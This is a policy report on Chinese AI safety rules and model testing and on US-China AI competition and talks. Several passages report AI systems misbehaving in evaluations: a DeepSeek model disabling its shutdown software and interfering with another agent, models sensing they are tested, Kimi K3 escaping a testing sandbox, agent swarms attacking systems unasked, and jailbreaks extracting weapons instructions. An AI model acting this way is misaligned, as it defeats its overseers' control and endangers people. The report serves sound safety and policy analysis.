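China may pass more demanding AI laws. A Chinese diplomat told a United Nations meeting in August 2026 that the country was speeding up work on broader AI legislation, and Thorbecke reports that officials have since announced plans for a law covering AI's whole life cycle. Previous changes have often been modest. AI Safety in China reported in late 2025 that the revised Cybersecurity Law gained a clause on AI that created no new legal duties, and that a standard on AI emergencies mentions frontier risks only briefly. Courts are also beginning to set limits. Yablonskaya (2026) reports in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor,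 Issue 2 (October 2026)* that, under an opinion from the Supreme People's Court, a provider of AI software is liable for harm only if it was at fault. According to the official commentary, developers and providers have a heavier duty of care when their systems are more autonomous.

### What tests of Chinese models have found

State bodies have started to test for more than forbidden opinions, though they publish little. On July 13, 2026, a research centre under the industry ministry invited companies and experts to help build a national safety benchmark. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) lists the benchmark's six dimensions: content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy protection and trustworthiness. The benchmark is meant to cover 31 risks, using automated stress tests with human oversight. The centre was only beginning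 the work, so there are no results. Loss of control is not one of the six dimensions, although tests of value alignment might reveal some of its causes.

CAICT has gone further and run tests. It found high risks, and most of the coding models it examined lacked safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks. But ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* notes that most of the results are anonymous. Without names, customers cannot avoid the worst models and foreign observers cannot tell whether a particular company has improved.

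The Shanghai AI Lab, a large state-backed institution, published a broader study in July 2025 that evaluated 18 language models in seven areas of frontier risk. Most of the models showed biological and chemical risks, and several showed warning signs of strategic deception, meaning they might mislead people to reach a goal. Knight and Singer (2026), in *America and China Can Make AI Safer*, point out that leading American developers had reported similar problems in models from both countries. Researchers close to the Chinese state were therefore looking for the same dangers that worry their American counterparts, and were willing to publish what they found.

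Smaller Chinese groups have tested for loss of control directly. In October 2026 Fangcun AI, a Beijing organisation whose core members come from Tsinghua University, ran 34 evaluations on a new DeepSeek model. When the model learned that a shutdown was imminent, it disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests. When Fangcun explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, the figure fell to 2%. In another task, the model stopped another agent's program to free memory, despite an instruction not to interfere. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that the model did better than earlier DeepSeek V4 systems in several tests, including one on blackmail.

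Fangcun took no money, computing resources or special access from DeepSeek, which makes its criticism and praise easier to trust. But the model often seemed to detect that it was being tested, so it may behave differently in ordinary use. Thorbecke describes a similar study, by a Shanghai laboratory with ties to Fudan University, that found the basic ingredients of loss of control in five leading open-weight models.

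Foreign governments have focused more on misuse. Knight and Singer cite American government research showing that DeepSeek's R1-0528 accepted malicious instructions 12 times as often as leading American models. The model also gave harmful responses to standard jailbreaks (tricks for getting past a model's safety controls) 94% of the time, versus 8% for comparable American systems.

Later results are more mixed. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai (also called Zhipu), blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models and helped with developing cyberattacks. It also found that the model may be more resistant to jailbreaks and hijacking than other Chinese open-weight models. In July 2026, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute reported that the safeguards on Moonshot's Kimi K3 did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. *China's Kimi K3 well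 behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that the model was much less capable of such operations than the top American models, scoring 32.2% against their average of 76.2%. In August, Kimi K3 got around the British institute's testing sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it.

CAISI has an interest in the outcome, since it describes itself as part of an effort to "secure and advance American leadership in AI". Its criticism of Chinese models is therefore less surprising than its praise for GLM-5.2's resistance to attack. Still, others can check the behaviour it tests, and Chinese testers also found weak safeguards in coding models.

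### What companies disclose and what they give up

Chinese developers have published very little about the safety of particular models. SemiAnalysis, a Californian research firm, reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 15, 2026. It found published safety results for only 31 of them, nine of which had results by launch, and no safety disclosure of any kind for 813 (China Economic Review, *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models*, 2026).

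A company may test its models without publishing the results. Lee cites a report that DeepSeek does this for frontier risks. The count also gives a minor model from 2021 the same weight as a flagship from 2026, and it covers no American companies, so it cannot show how far China lags. It does show how little an outsider could have learned from most Chinese releases.

In the following weeks, several companies disclosed more about their models' safety or took more precautions. Thorbecke reports that Tencent published an 81-page system card, a document describing a model's abilities and risks, for its Hy4 model. The card included outside evaluations of frontier risks, a first for a major Chinese AI company. DeepSeek commissioned a third party to examine whether its V4 Pro system could escape human control. Zhipu carried out security reviews and then released the weights of GLM-5.3 in stages.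 Alibaba kept its most powerful model closed, though it may also have had commercial reasons, since a closed model is easier to charge for.

According to China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026), Moonshot deliberately limited Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to carry out cyberattacks, though it strengthened the model's coding and financial research.

When Kimi K3.1 Pro launched in October, Franzen (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that Moonshot planned to publish the weights on November 4. By early December, the model led the open-weight field. People who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, as CAISI noted of GLM-5.2, and a skilled user could also train it further to restore abilities its developer had limited. Moonshot's restraint therefore protects less than it would in a closed model.

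Chinese companies have also made broader promises. Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the original signatories of the 2024 Seoul commitments on frontier AI safety, and others later joined a domestic pledge. The Shanghai AI Lab, a research institution, has published a framework with "yellow lines" and "red lines" for dangerous capabilities.

The most direct comparison with foreign companies comes from the *AI Safety Index* (2026) by the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the July edition, a panel of independent experts graded nine companies in six areas. Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Of the three Chinese companies, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai avoided a failing grade, but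 DeepSeek failed, as did America's xAI and France's Mistral.

No Chinese company matched the American leaders, but nationality did not reliably predict how the other companies ranked. The reviewers also criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping earlier promises to pause at dangerous thresholds. The institute wants its grades to put pressure on companies, and its chair says the companies are "sprinting toward a cliff", so it has little reason to flatter any of them. The panel relies heavily on visible practices, so a company that tests in private will tend to score badly.

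### How much safety research China produces

Concordia AI published the latest edition of its *State of AI Safety in China* report in July 2026. It counted 57 Chinese papers on frontier AI safety in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). That is an increase of nearly 60%, though comparing two single months may exaggerate or hide the trend. Counting papers also gives a minor result the same weight as a major one.

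Universities host most of the research groups, and published donation figures do not show how much money reaches independent researchers. Sheehan considers technical research on frontier safety newer in China than in the United States, though he expects Chinese researchers may produce breakthroughs. The researchers' influence on companies is harder to measure than their output. Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Lab, chairs a new AI safety working group at TC260, which is a sign of official standing. AI Safety in China reported that he called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" at the group's first meeting, on March 31, 2026. One of his deputies comes from a research institute of the police ministry.

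### How the observers read the evidence

Observers who know most of these facts still reach different conclusions, partly because of where they work and what they study. The leanings in the table are inferred from each observer's role and published arguments, and a leaning does not make an observer's findings false.

Lily Kuo reported on Chinese doubts about American warnings for the New York Times in September 2026, and The Straits Times ran the same article as *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026). *Red Lines* (2026) comes from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

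| Observer | Base and funding | Likely leaning | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concordia AI | Beijing consultancy | Favours cooperation and needs access in China | Attention to frontier risks is growing, but few binding duties follow |
| Sheehan, Carnegie | Washington think tank with an endowment and outside donors | Favours limited engagement | China is experienced in regulation and newer to frontier safety research |
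| Lee, Special Competitive Studies Project | American group founded and financed by Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google | Wants the United States to stay ahead | China's debate is about control and speed |
| Reuters, in The Straits Times | Commercial news agency | Relies on public documents and statements | Officials take loss of control seriously enough to plan for it |
| Kuo, in The Straits Times | American newspaper that lives on subscriptions and advertising | Explains China to readers who know Silicon Valley's fears | Doomsday warnings feel remote and Western to many in China |
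| Thorbecke | Columnist at Bloomberg, a financial data and news company | Rejects China as an excuse for American haste | Chinese companies are becoming more serious |
| China Media Project | Research group that began at the University of Hong Kong | Studies censorship and propaganda, so looks for political motives | National strategy comes before safety |
| *Red Lines* | Washington think tank that names its donors | Focuses on American national security | Chinese AI is a serious and growing threat to the United States |

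Concordia is the observer closest to the people it studies. *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks of Advanced AI* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that its staff visited OpenAI in San Francisco in October 2026 to discuss international cooperation. The China Media Project counts it among the "well-connected groups" that amplify Beijing's promises. Concordia therefore has reason to judge China's effort generously, which gives extra weight to its newsletter's reports of CAICT's low ranking of loss of control and the empty AI clause in the Cybersecurity Law.

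The sharpest criticism comes from Alex Colville of the China Media Project, in response to a *Nature* article that praised China as the world's leader in AI governance. In late 2025 his group used a simple, years-old trick to get instructions for making drugs, explosives and anthrax from DeepSeek and Alibaba chatbots. OpenAI had closed that loophole long before, and it terminated the group's accounts after one attempt. Colville asks why a country so devoted to regulating AI lags on such a basic protection.

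He argues that Beijing puts national strategy ahead of safety when the two conflict. He points to open-weight models, which officials promote even though Chinese experts know the risks, and to local governments that ignored environmental rules for the sake of growth. The argument explains the pattern well, but the history of pollution is only an analogy, and his tests came before the steps companies took in autumn 2026. Moonshot reduced its model's hacking ability, which is a small counterexample, but it also decided to publish the weights, which fits his account.

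Lee reaches a similar conclusion by looking at institutions. The security ministry and the CAC press for control, while the planning and industry ministries press for speed. The government wants the use of AI agents and similar products to pass 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Lee judges that experts on frontier risks have much less authority than either camp, and public military doctrine shows little support for restraint. Zhou's post at TC260 suggests that these experts have some access to policymaking, though the framework he can influence remains voluntary.

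Thorbecke is hopeful because she thinks a party obsessed with control has little incentive to let autonomous machines operate unchecked. Kuo's article describes how Beijing might respond to a rogue system: "pull the plug", black out the internet and round up those responsible. Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable, according to a later version of the Reuters report published by the Singaporean broadcaster Channel NewsAsia. That confidence could lead a government to respond quickly to an emergency but be slow to prevent one. Responding quickly would be little help against a system that had copied itself abroad.

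### Facts, forecasts and the meaning of "safety"

Outside observers agree on several points. China has many AI rules, the first of which were meant to control information. Official documents have named loss of control over AI as a risk since 2024. Chinese companies disclosed little before the autumn of 2026, and their safeguards against misuse have generally been weaker than those of leading American companies. Beijing has also rejected calls for a slowdown, so no observer presents its rules as a decision to slow AI development.

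Much of the remaining disagreement is about what counts as safety. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and Lee argues that it blurs the distinctions between frontier risk, public safety and the security of the regime. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) also warns that Chinese and foreign ideas of safe AI differ fundamentally. China's effort is enormous if it includes every rule made in the name of *anquan*, but much smaller, and mostly recent and voluntary, if it includes only measures against loss of control or mass-casualty weapons.

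The two meanings overlap for some dangers. An AI system that escaped its operators in China would threaten the Party as well as the public, so even a government concerned only with its own power would want to prevent that. It would have less reason to stop a foreigner from using a downloaded Chinese model to attack a hospital in another country. The evidence fits this division fairly well. Official texts increasingly discuss loss of control, while tests of Chinese models keep showing weak protection against misuse.

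Even if Sheehan and Colville agreed on what "safety" means, they could still disagree about whether Chinese regulators will accept a real loss of speed to protect it. Both would be forecasting, with few cases on record so far in which regulators had to choose between the two. If regulators stopped a leading company from releasing a model because it could evade its operators, outsiders would learn more from that decision than from a fourth version of the framework.

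## Should the rival's record change the decision? The competing answers

Many people in the debate think American policy should not depend on China's safety record. Some of them want the United States to stay ahead whatever China does, and others want it to be careful regardless. A third group would match China's conduct, and a fourth would hold back only under an agreement with China that each side could check. The four groups disagree about how dangerous racing is, how much a country gives up by being careful, and how harmful losing would be.

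### Stay ahead, whatever China does

In September 2026, Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk asked the AI industry to slow down. Two days later, Trump told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). He called the people asking for a slowdown a negative force. He said the only guardrail AI needed was "a strong and smart president" (Chitwood, 2026, *Trump Says the Only AI Guardrail Needed Is 'A Strong and Smart President'*). He also called the campaign a conspiracy that benefits China (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*). None of these remarks depends on how careful Chinese laboratories are, because if only winning matters, losing to a careful Chinese laboratory is still a defeat.

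Trump's administration has been more cautious than his speeches suggest. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a report from the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, describes a secret system that amounts to licensing for the most advanced models. The government also used export controls to take two Anthropic models off the market for weeks. It exempted Chinese open-weight models from the secret system, so American developers faced more restrictions in the United States than Chinese developers did.

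In *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) adds a strategy to Trump's view. Leavy argues that a country can win by providing the open-weight model that everyone else builds on or by reaching superintelligence first, and that pacing would hurt both efforts. Inspectors and recalls do not suit a model that anyone can download and change. China already leads in open-weight models, and users downloaded the Qwen model three billion times in six months.

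In May, Anthropic had made its own case for an American lead. Its *2028* (2026) describes two possible futures. In one, Washington has closed the loopholes in its export controls and curbed distillation (training a model on the answers of a rival's model), and American AI is 12 to 24 months ahead. In the other, Washington has done neither, and Chinese models are only a few months behind.

Anthropic describes Chinese safety practice as weaker than American practice, but it mainly fears what the Chinese government could do with AI that works as intended. Authoritarian governments have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and AI could replace those people. China's army already uses DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. If a Chinese company had built Anthropic's Mythos Preview first, Beijing would have had first use of a system that autonomously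 finds software flaws and combines them into attacks.

Unlike Trump, Anthropic wants the lead partly for safety. It argues that a close race would push companies to skip precautions and make governments reluctant to require them. It also supports safety talks with Chinese experts, and expects those talks to go best when the United States is far ahead. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made a similar claim on the day the paper came out, saying that Beijing is interested in guardrails because the United States is ahead (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). In most of the race models, a larger lead is safer, although a capable state that has fallen behind may gamble.

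The weakest part of this position is the claim that a Chinese lead would be harmful, which its supporters mostly assert without argument. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, makes this objection to Amodei, who wrote in September that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger" to the world. Bauschard asks which capabilities China would lead in, by how much and for how long. A high benchmark score is not enough to produce drones, which also require minerals, factories, engineers and supply chains. He adds that an overwhelming American lead might make Beijing think it is running out of time to act, and so provoke an attack on Taiwan or on American AI projects.

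Bauschard also argues that Amodei contradicts himself by warning that AI may escape human control while assuming that in Chinese hands it would be an obedient weapon. This objection is less convincing, because the passage Bauschard quotes treats the two dangers as alternatives. Amodei says that Chinese projects would risk losing control of their AI and that, even if they kept control, China could dominate democracies militarily.

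Supporters of a lead can answer part of the objection by pointing to the threat of cyberattacks. Bauschard accepts that China would have a serious advantage if it could attack American infrastructure in ways the United States could not detect or counter. Early access also helps defenders. With Mythos Preview, the makers of Firefox fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. In Stanford FSI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, Anthropic's Chhabra says that having superior cyber capabilities for six to nine months "really matters".

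These examples show that a lead of a few months is valuable, but not that it would let one country dominate another. In Anthropic's second scenario, China is a few months behind, roughly the same gap as in public comparisons in December 2026. Some of the harms in that scenario should therefore already be visible, though the same gap could matter much more in 2028, when the models will be stronger.

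According to the calculation for one country, anyone who would race even against a careful rival must believe both that losing would be almost as bad as a catastrophe, not just a grave harm, and that speed adds little danger. Anthropic's case for racing needs weaker assumptions, because Anthropic would extend the lead mainly by slowing China down, not by cutting American safety work.

### Be careful, whatever China does

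If the most likely source of a disaster is a country's own laboratories, it has reason to take precautions even when its rival takes none. The usual reply is that precautions would cost it the race. In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, written in 2025, the blogger Scott Alexander estimates how much they would cost:

1. The United States has about ten times as much compute as China. Alexander takes this to be worth a lead of one to two years.
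2. The main safety bills would require the largest companies to publish a safety policy and the rules their models follow. Companies would also have to protect whistleblowers, and test whether their models could help to cause mass casualties.
3. Two nonprofits that run such tests, METR and Apollo Research, spend perhaps $5 million and $15 million a year. Alexander allows $25 million for a company to do the same work. The next generation of models might cost $25 billion or more to train, so testing would add about a thousandth.
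4. People who work in AI laboratories told him that staff, complexity and delay would bring the total nearer to 1%. Outside audits and chips that report their location might add another 1%.
5. An American company that could have trained a model ten times as large as China's best could now train one 9.8 times as large.

If every tenfold increase in compute is worth the same amount of time, we can convert these figures into days and months. Alexander cites a projection of what would happen if Washington let China buy advanced chips, and the last row of the table uses it.

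| Change | Compute advantage that remains | Time lost from a lead of one to two years |
|---|---|---|
| Safety adds 2% to training costs | 9.8 times | 3 to 6 days |
| Safety adds 10% | 9.1 times | 15 to 30 days |
| Safety doubles training costs | 5 times | 4 to 7 months |
| Washington allows the chip sales | About 2 times | 8 to 17 months |

The comparison with chip sales is Alexander's best argument against people who oppose safety rules because of China. Some of them, including David Sacks, also wanted to loosen the chip restrictions, which would have reduced the lead far more than safety rules would.

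Two of Alexander's assumptions look weaker in late 2026. One estimate now puts the American compute advantage at about sevenfold, and public comparisons put the lead over Chinese models at three to seven months. Chhabra estimates the lead at six to nine months and thinks it would be about 18 months without distillation. Distillation may therefore have cancelled much of the benefit of having more chips.

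The conclusion about cheap precautions still holds after these changes. If a sevenfold compute advantage is worth only three to seven months, extra compute gains less time than Alexander thought, and a 2% cost also loses less time, about one or two days.

The more important assumption is that safety costs only a little money. Alexander considers whether his 1% should have been 10%, and whether ten such rules might follow. That would roughly double training costs, and he accepts that it might change the outcome of a close race. His estimate also leaves out rules that make a company wait, and spending more may not make up for the lost time. The slower pace that AI executives asked for in 2026 would cause this kind of delay.

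The estimate also doesn't apply to everything that people call AI regulation. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 requires institutions such as schools, hospitals and businesses to check whether their AI systems discriminate. Alexander thinks laws like this could discourage people from using AI at all, and China hopes to win by putting AI to use faster. But he expects some safety rules to lengthen the American lead. A data centre secure enough to contain a hostile AI also keeps out Chinese spies, and chips that report their location would be harder to smuggle.

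A stronger objection is that precautions that are easy to take may add little safety. A company could run every test, publish every policy and still lose control of a system it did not understand. Its precautions would also do nothing to prevent an accident in China.

But these are reasons to do more, not to skip precautions that cause little delay. Suppose a precaution lowers a country's chance of arriving first from 60% to 59%, and the chance that its victory ends in catastrophe from 10% to 8%. The precaution is worth taking however careless the rival is, unless the country would prefer a catastrophe to the rival's safe victory. To accept this answer, a government must believe that racing carries some danger and that precautions reduce it at least slightly with little delay. It does not need to decide how bad a Chinese victory would be, because even a government that dreads losing can accept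 a delay of a few days.

### Match what China does

Tse argues in TIME that China's efforts leave the United States no excuse. That should persuade people who think the United States should match China's level of caution. Bessent seems close to that position. On September 8, 2026, he said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The Center for American Progress points out that this could be good or bad news for supporters of a slowdown, since Chinese cooperation might change his mind, or he might find another reason to refuse.

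Matching a rival's conduct seems fair, and it gives the rival a reason to be careful. If the United States would race no matter what China did, China could not influence American policy by improving its conduct. Tse can use this rule to argue with people who accept it, even if he doesn't accept it. But anyone he persuades this way would have to change their mind if China's record got worse.

A government also has to decide which part of the rival's conduct to match. China has many binding AI rules, but it has rejected calls for a slowdown. The United States would regulate more if it matched China's rules, but it would race if it matched China's speed. Tse points to the rules and tests, and Bessent points to the speed, so both could be right about China and still recommend opposite policies.

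A worse problem arises if both governments follow the rule. Once both are racing, each sees a rival that is not holding back, so neither has a reason to stop. A single mistake can also start a race between two governments that are holding back. If each has a 10% chance every year of wrongly concluding that its careful rival has become careless, there is about a 65% chance that at least one of them will make this mistake within five years.

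Beijing has its own version of the rule. Before the talks planned for September, Chinese state television said in a post that the United States must first show that any rules it proposes would bind its own companies. The Center for American Progress replies that American law already does much of this. State attorneys general are investigating OpenAI, and an Illinois law will require outside audits of the most advanced models from January 2028.

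One country could go first with a measure that would barely slow it down. Alexander suggests that an American signal of seriousness about safety might give people in China who favour safety more room to act. If the signal failed, the United States would have lost a few days.

This reply also limits what matching can add. A precaution that takes a few days is worth taking even if China does nothing. A good Chinese record is not enough to justify a measure that would use up the whole lead, because China could change its conduct once the lead was gone. The record is most useful for deciding on measures that cause delays of weeks or a few months, which a country might be able to sustain for a while but not indefinitely.

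Supporters of matching must therefore believe that safety requires a noticeable sacrifice and that losing would be bad but not ruinous. They must also believe that racing is a good response to a careless rival, even though racing gained almost nothing in the calculation for one country.

### Hold back together, and check

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter warning that AI might develop faster than people could understand or control it. They urged the American government to support international efforts to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but the letter did not specify how pacing would work. OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed it, according to the Center for American Progress. The signatories know the technology well, and a slowdown could hurt their employers. But the slowdown they asked for would also bind competitors,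 so it would hurt their employers less than slowing down alone.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. Since about the summer, AI had been speeding up its own development. And a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Within 6 to 12 months, he feared, a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet. He proposed three steps:

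- Companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees.
- Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of development, with help from their governments.
- Democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they could verify compliance.

Amodei wants to keep the American lead. In a passage that Bauschard discusses, he argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead, since otherwise Chinese projects could overtake them. In the same essay, he asked Washington to limit chip sales, keep chipmaking equipment from China, and crack down on smuggling and the use of data centres abroad, as Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*.

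Amodei repeated the position in November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

A commenter on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) illustrates the case against stopping alone with hypothetical numbers. If AI has an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic develops it quickly, but only 60% when a competitor does, Anthropic would make things worse by dropping out. The reasoning is sound if the numbers are right, but every developer can believe that it is the careful one, and a Chinese company that believed this would also refuse to stop.

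Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects to a related part of Amodei's strategy. Amodei wants Anthropic to lead so that competitors will copy its safety practices, which he calls a "race to the top". Mowshowitz thinks that even Anthropic's practices are far from adequate, and that the company also pushes others to race to superintelligence by staying in front. But he agrees that the United States is far enough ahead of China to take reasonable precautions.

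### How much time a lead can buy

In November, Amodei also announced that Anthropic had, on its own, delayed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and he said no incident had prompted the decision. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from developing capabilities to projects such as alignment.

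Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), who reports this estimate in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks it is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay.

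The delay is therefore weak evidence of restraint, since a company that did not care about safety could also accept losing a few days. Another LessWrong commenter wondered whether Anthropic had finished one round of pretraining and would spend the six weeks on later stages of training, as it might have done anyway, and outsiders cannot easily tell. Moving 100 employees away from capabilities research was probably a bigger sacrifice for the company than the delay.

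Lifland expects more from waiting periods, in which a company may not use a new model to help develop later ones. Amodei recommends that the law require 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic will experiment with 14. The table compares the AI Futures Project's estimated delays with the size of the American lead.

| Measure or lead | Time |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week training delay | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2 to 3 days later |
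| A 14-day waiting period throughout the period of rapid progress | AI fully automates AI research about 2 weeks later, and nearly all white-collar work about 4 weeks later |
| A waiting period of 60 to 90 days | The same milestones arrive about 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months later |
| American lead in public comparisons | 3 to 7 months |
| American lead in Amodei's account | Rarely more than 6 to 12 months |
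| Lead that Anthropic hopes to secure by 2028 | 12 to 24 months |

The longer waiting period could use up most of America's current lead if China did not wait too. The actual loss would probably be smaller, because Chinese companies that learn from American models would slow down when American companies did.

Amodei thinks an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the risk. But if democracies can slow down only by the size of their lead, a lead of 6 to 12 months gives them at most one year. To slow down for two, they would need either a much longer lead or an agreement with China, and the export controls that might lengthen the lead also make Beijing less willing to agree.

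Lifland thinks that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years, so a domestic slowdown cannot be enough. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try hard to negotiate. If China seemed determined to race anyway, he would resume development as slowly as the United States could without losing. He would pause regardless of China's past record, but the length of the pause would depend on how China responded to it.

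Verification is the obvious difficulty. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes Anthropic as saying that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and that a country that secretly continued them could inherit the lead. Anthropic adds that earlier arms control systems took decades to build. Amodei's evaluators are a start, and Anthropic has begun working with some, but evaluators inside American companies cannot report on what happens in Chinese ones.

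The Center for American Progress replies that the two governments can begin talking about the pace of AI development if they share an interest, even if they don't trust each other. Because a rogue AI could threaten the Communist Party's rule, Chinese leaders have a selfish reason to want restraint, especially from American companies. That shared interest is enough to start negotiations, but it does not prove that Beijing would keep an agreement when it could gain by cheating.

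Holding back only if the rival does too makes most sense when racing is very dangerous, safety work will take longer than the country's lead allows, and losing would be too harmful to risk by stopping alone. A government that thought safety work needed only a few extra weeks could take that time without China's agreement. One that feared a catastrophe much more than a Chinese victory might slow down even if China refused.

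One of the think tank's proposals would try to improve the rival's record instead of responding to it, by having both countries publish their research on alignment and on keeping AI under control. The think tank believes the United States might gain by publishing some of this work even if China published nothing, because Chinese developers could use it to make their own models safer. The proposal covers only safety techniques, but *Safety Not Guaranteed* found that even these can tempt states to deploy a dangerous technology sooner.

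## What distrust has done to the talks between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese leaders first agreed to hold government talks on AI in November 2023. Three years later, the most concrete results are a statement about nuclear weapons and a plan for an emergency line. Neither government has agreed to limit or slow any part of its AI development, and each suspects the other would use such an agreement to gain an advantage.

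### How the United States looks from Beijing

Chinese suspicion starts with American controls on advanced chips. In The Wire China, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge and the independent researcher Kristy Loke describe two other measures that have made cooperation on AI harder. The US Commerce Department put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on its Entity List, which restricts what American companies may supply to listed foreign organisations. The governments behind an international network of AI safety institutes, which test advanced models, excluded Chinese institutions.

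Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke favour more cooperation with China, so they have reason to stress the American obstacles. But the measures are a matter of public record. They also do practical harm, because government testers who never work together can't easily find out how good each other's tests are.

American calls for a slowdown look suspicious in Beijing because some of the people making them also want to keep China behind. Amodei argued for both in his September essay, and replies from Beijing called it "fearmongering" and a "Cold War playbook". Those phrases don't address his warning about swarms of AI agents, but the complaint about motive has some logic. The country in second place gains less from mutual restraint if the terms keep it there, so it needs more trust before it will hold back.

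Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, quote George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group, who says that China sees America's "zero sum" mindset as the main problem. Asia Times (2026) reported in the summer that Chinese state media and some commentators believed Washington wanted talks because it feared that Beijing was gaining the upper hand. They also predicted tighter American controls on Chinese AI, which came in November.

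Countries friendly to China have made a similar complaint. Pakistan, a founding member of an AI cooperation organisation that China launched in July, warned the UN Security Council on September 23 that steps taken in the name of safety "must not become instruments of denial of technology". At the same meeting, Clement Delangue, who heads the open-source AI platform Hugging Face, said his team had tried to use closed American models to fight off an attack by OpenAI's agents. The models' safeguards blocked the team, so it used an open Chinese model instead. Delangue's business depends on open models, but his story shows why people abroad can see an American safety measure as a restriction on everyone else.

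### The American safety record as evidence

A Chinese analyst trying to judge how much the United States would sacrifice for safety would get different answers from the president and his officials. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that Trump told the UN General Assembly on September 22 that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Two days later, before meeting Xi, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. He added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Department of Justice). Hours later, Xi stood beside him and said that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. By then, Trump's Treasury secretary had proposed a system for the two countries to warn each other about AI incidents.

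A president who publicly refuses to promise caution gives up some goodwill abroad, so his refusal is more informative than a promise would be. But Trump was also speaking to American voters, about six weeks before midterm elections, and may have cared more about their reaction than Beijing's.

On September 29, Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. "Super intelligence", or SI, is his administration's name for all AI, including today's systems. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, by January 31, 2027, so the companies may hire auditors before the standards are ready.

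The accord is better evidence than a speech, because outsiders may be able to check in January whether the six companies have hired auditors. However, hiring an auditor would barely slow a company that meant to race. The accord is also voluntary, so it does not meet Chinese state television's demand for rules that bind American companies.

Washington's review of new models before release may be stronger evidence. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026) calls the review voluntary in name only. The temporary withdrawal of two Anthropic models also hurt an American company, but Washington ordered it under export controls, so a Chinese observer could conclude that it was meant to keep the models away from foreigners.

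### What the official talks have produced

| Date | Meeting | Result on AI |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Biden and Xi, near San Francisco | Agreement to set up government talks |
| May 2024 | Officials in Geneva | First round of talks, with no announced agreement |
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi, Lima | Statement that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons |
| May 2026 | Trump and Xi, Beijing | Agreement to hold a new government dialogue |
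| September 20, 2026 | Bessent and He Lifeng, New York | First AI talks under Trump, and an American proposal for incident warnings |
| September 23–25, 2026 | Trump and Xi, Washington | Formal dialogue and a channel for AI incidents |
| November 19, 2026 | Trump and Xi, Shenzhen | By Bessent's account, agreement that humans must be involved in major military decisions |

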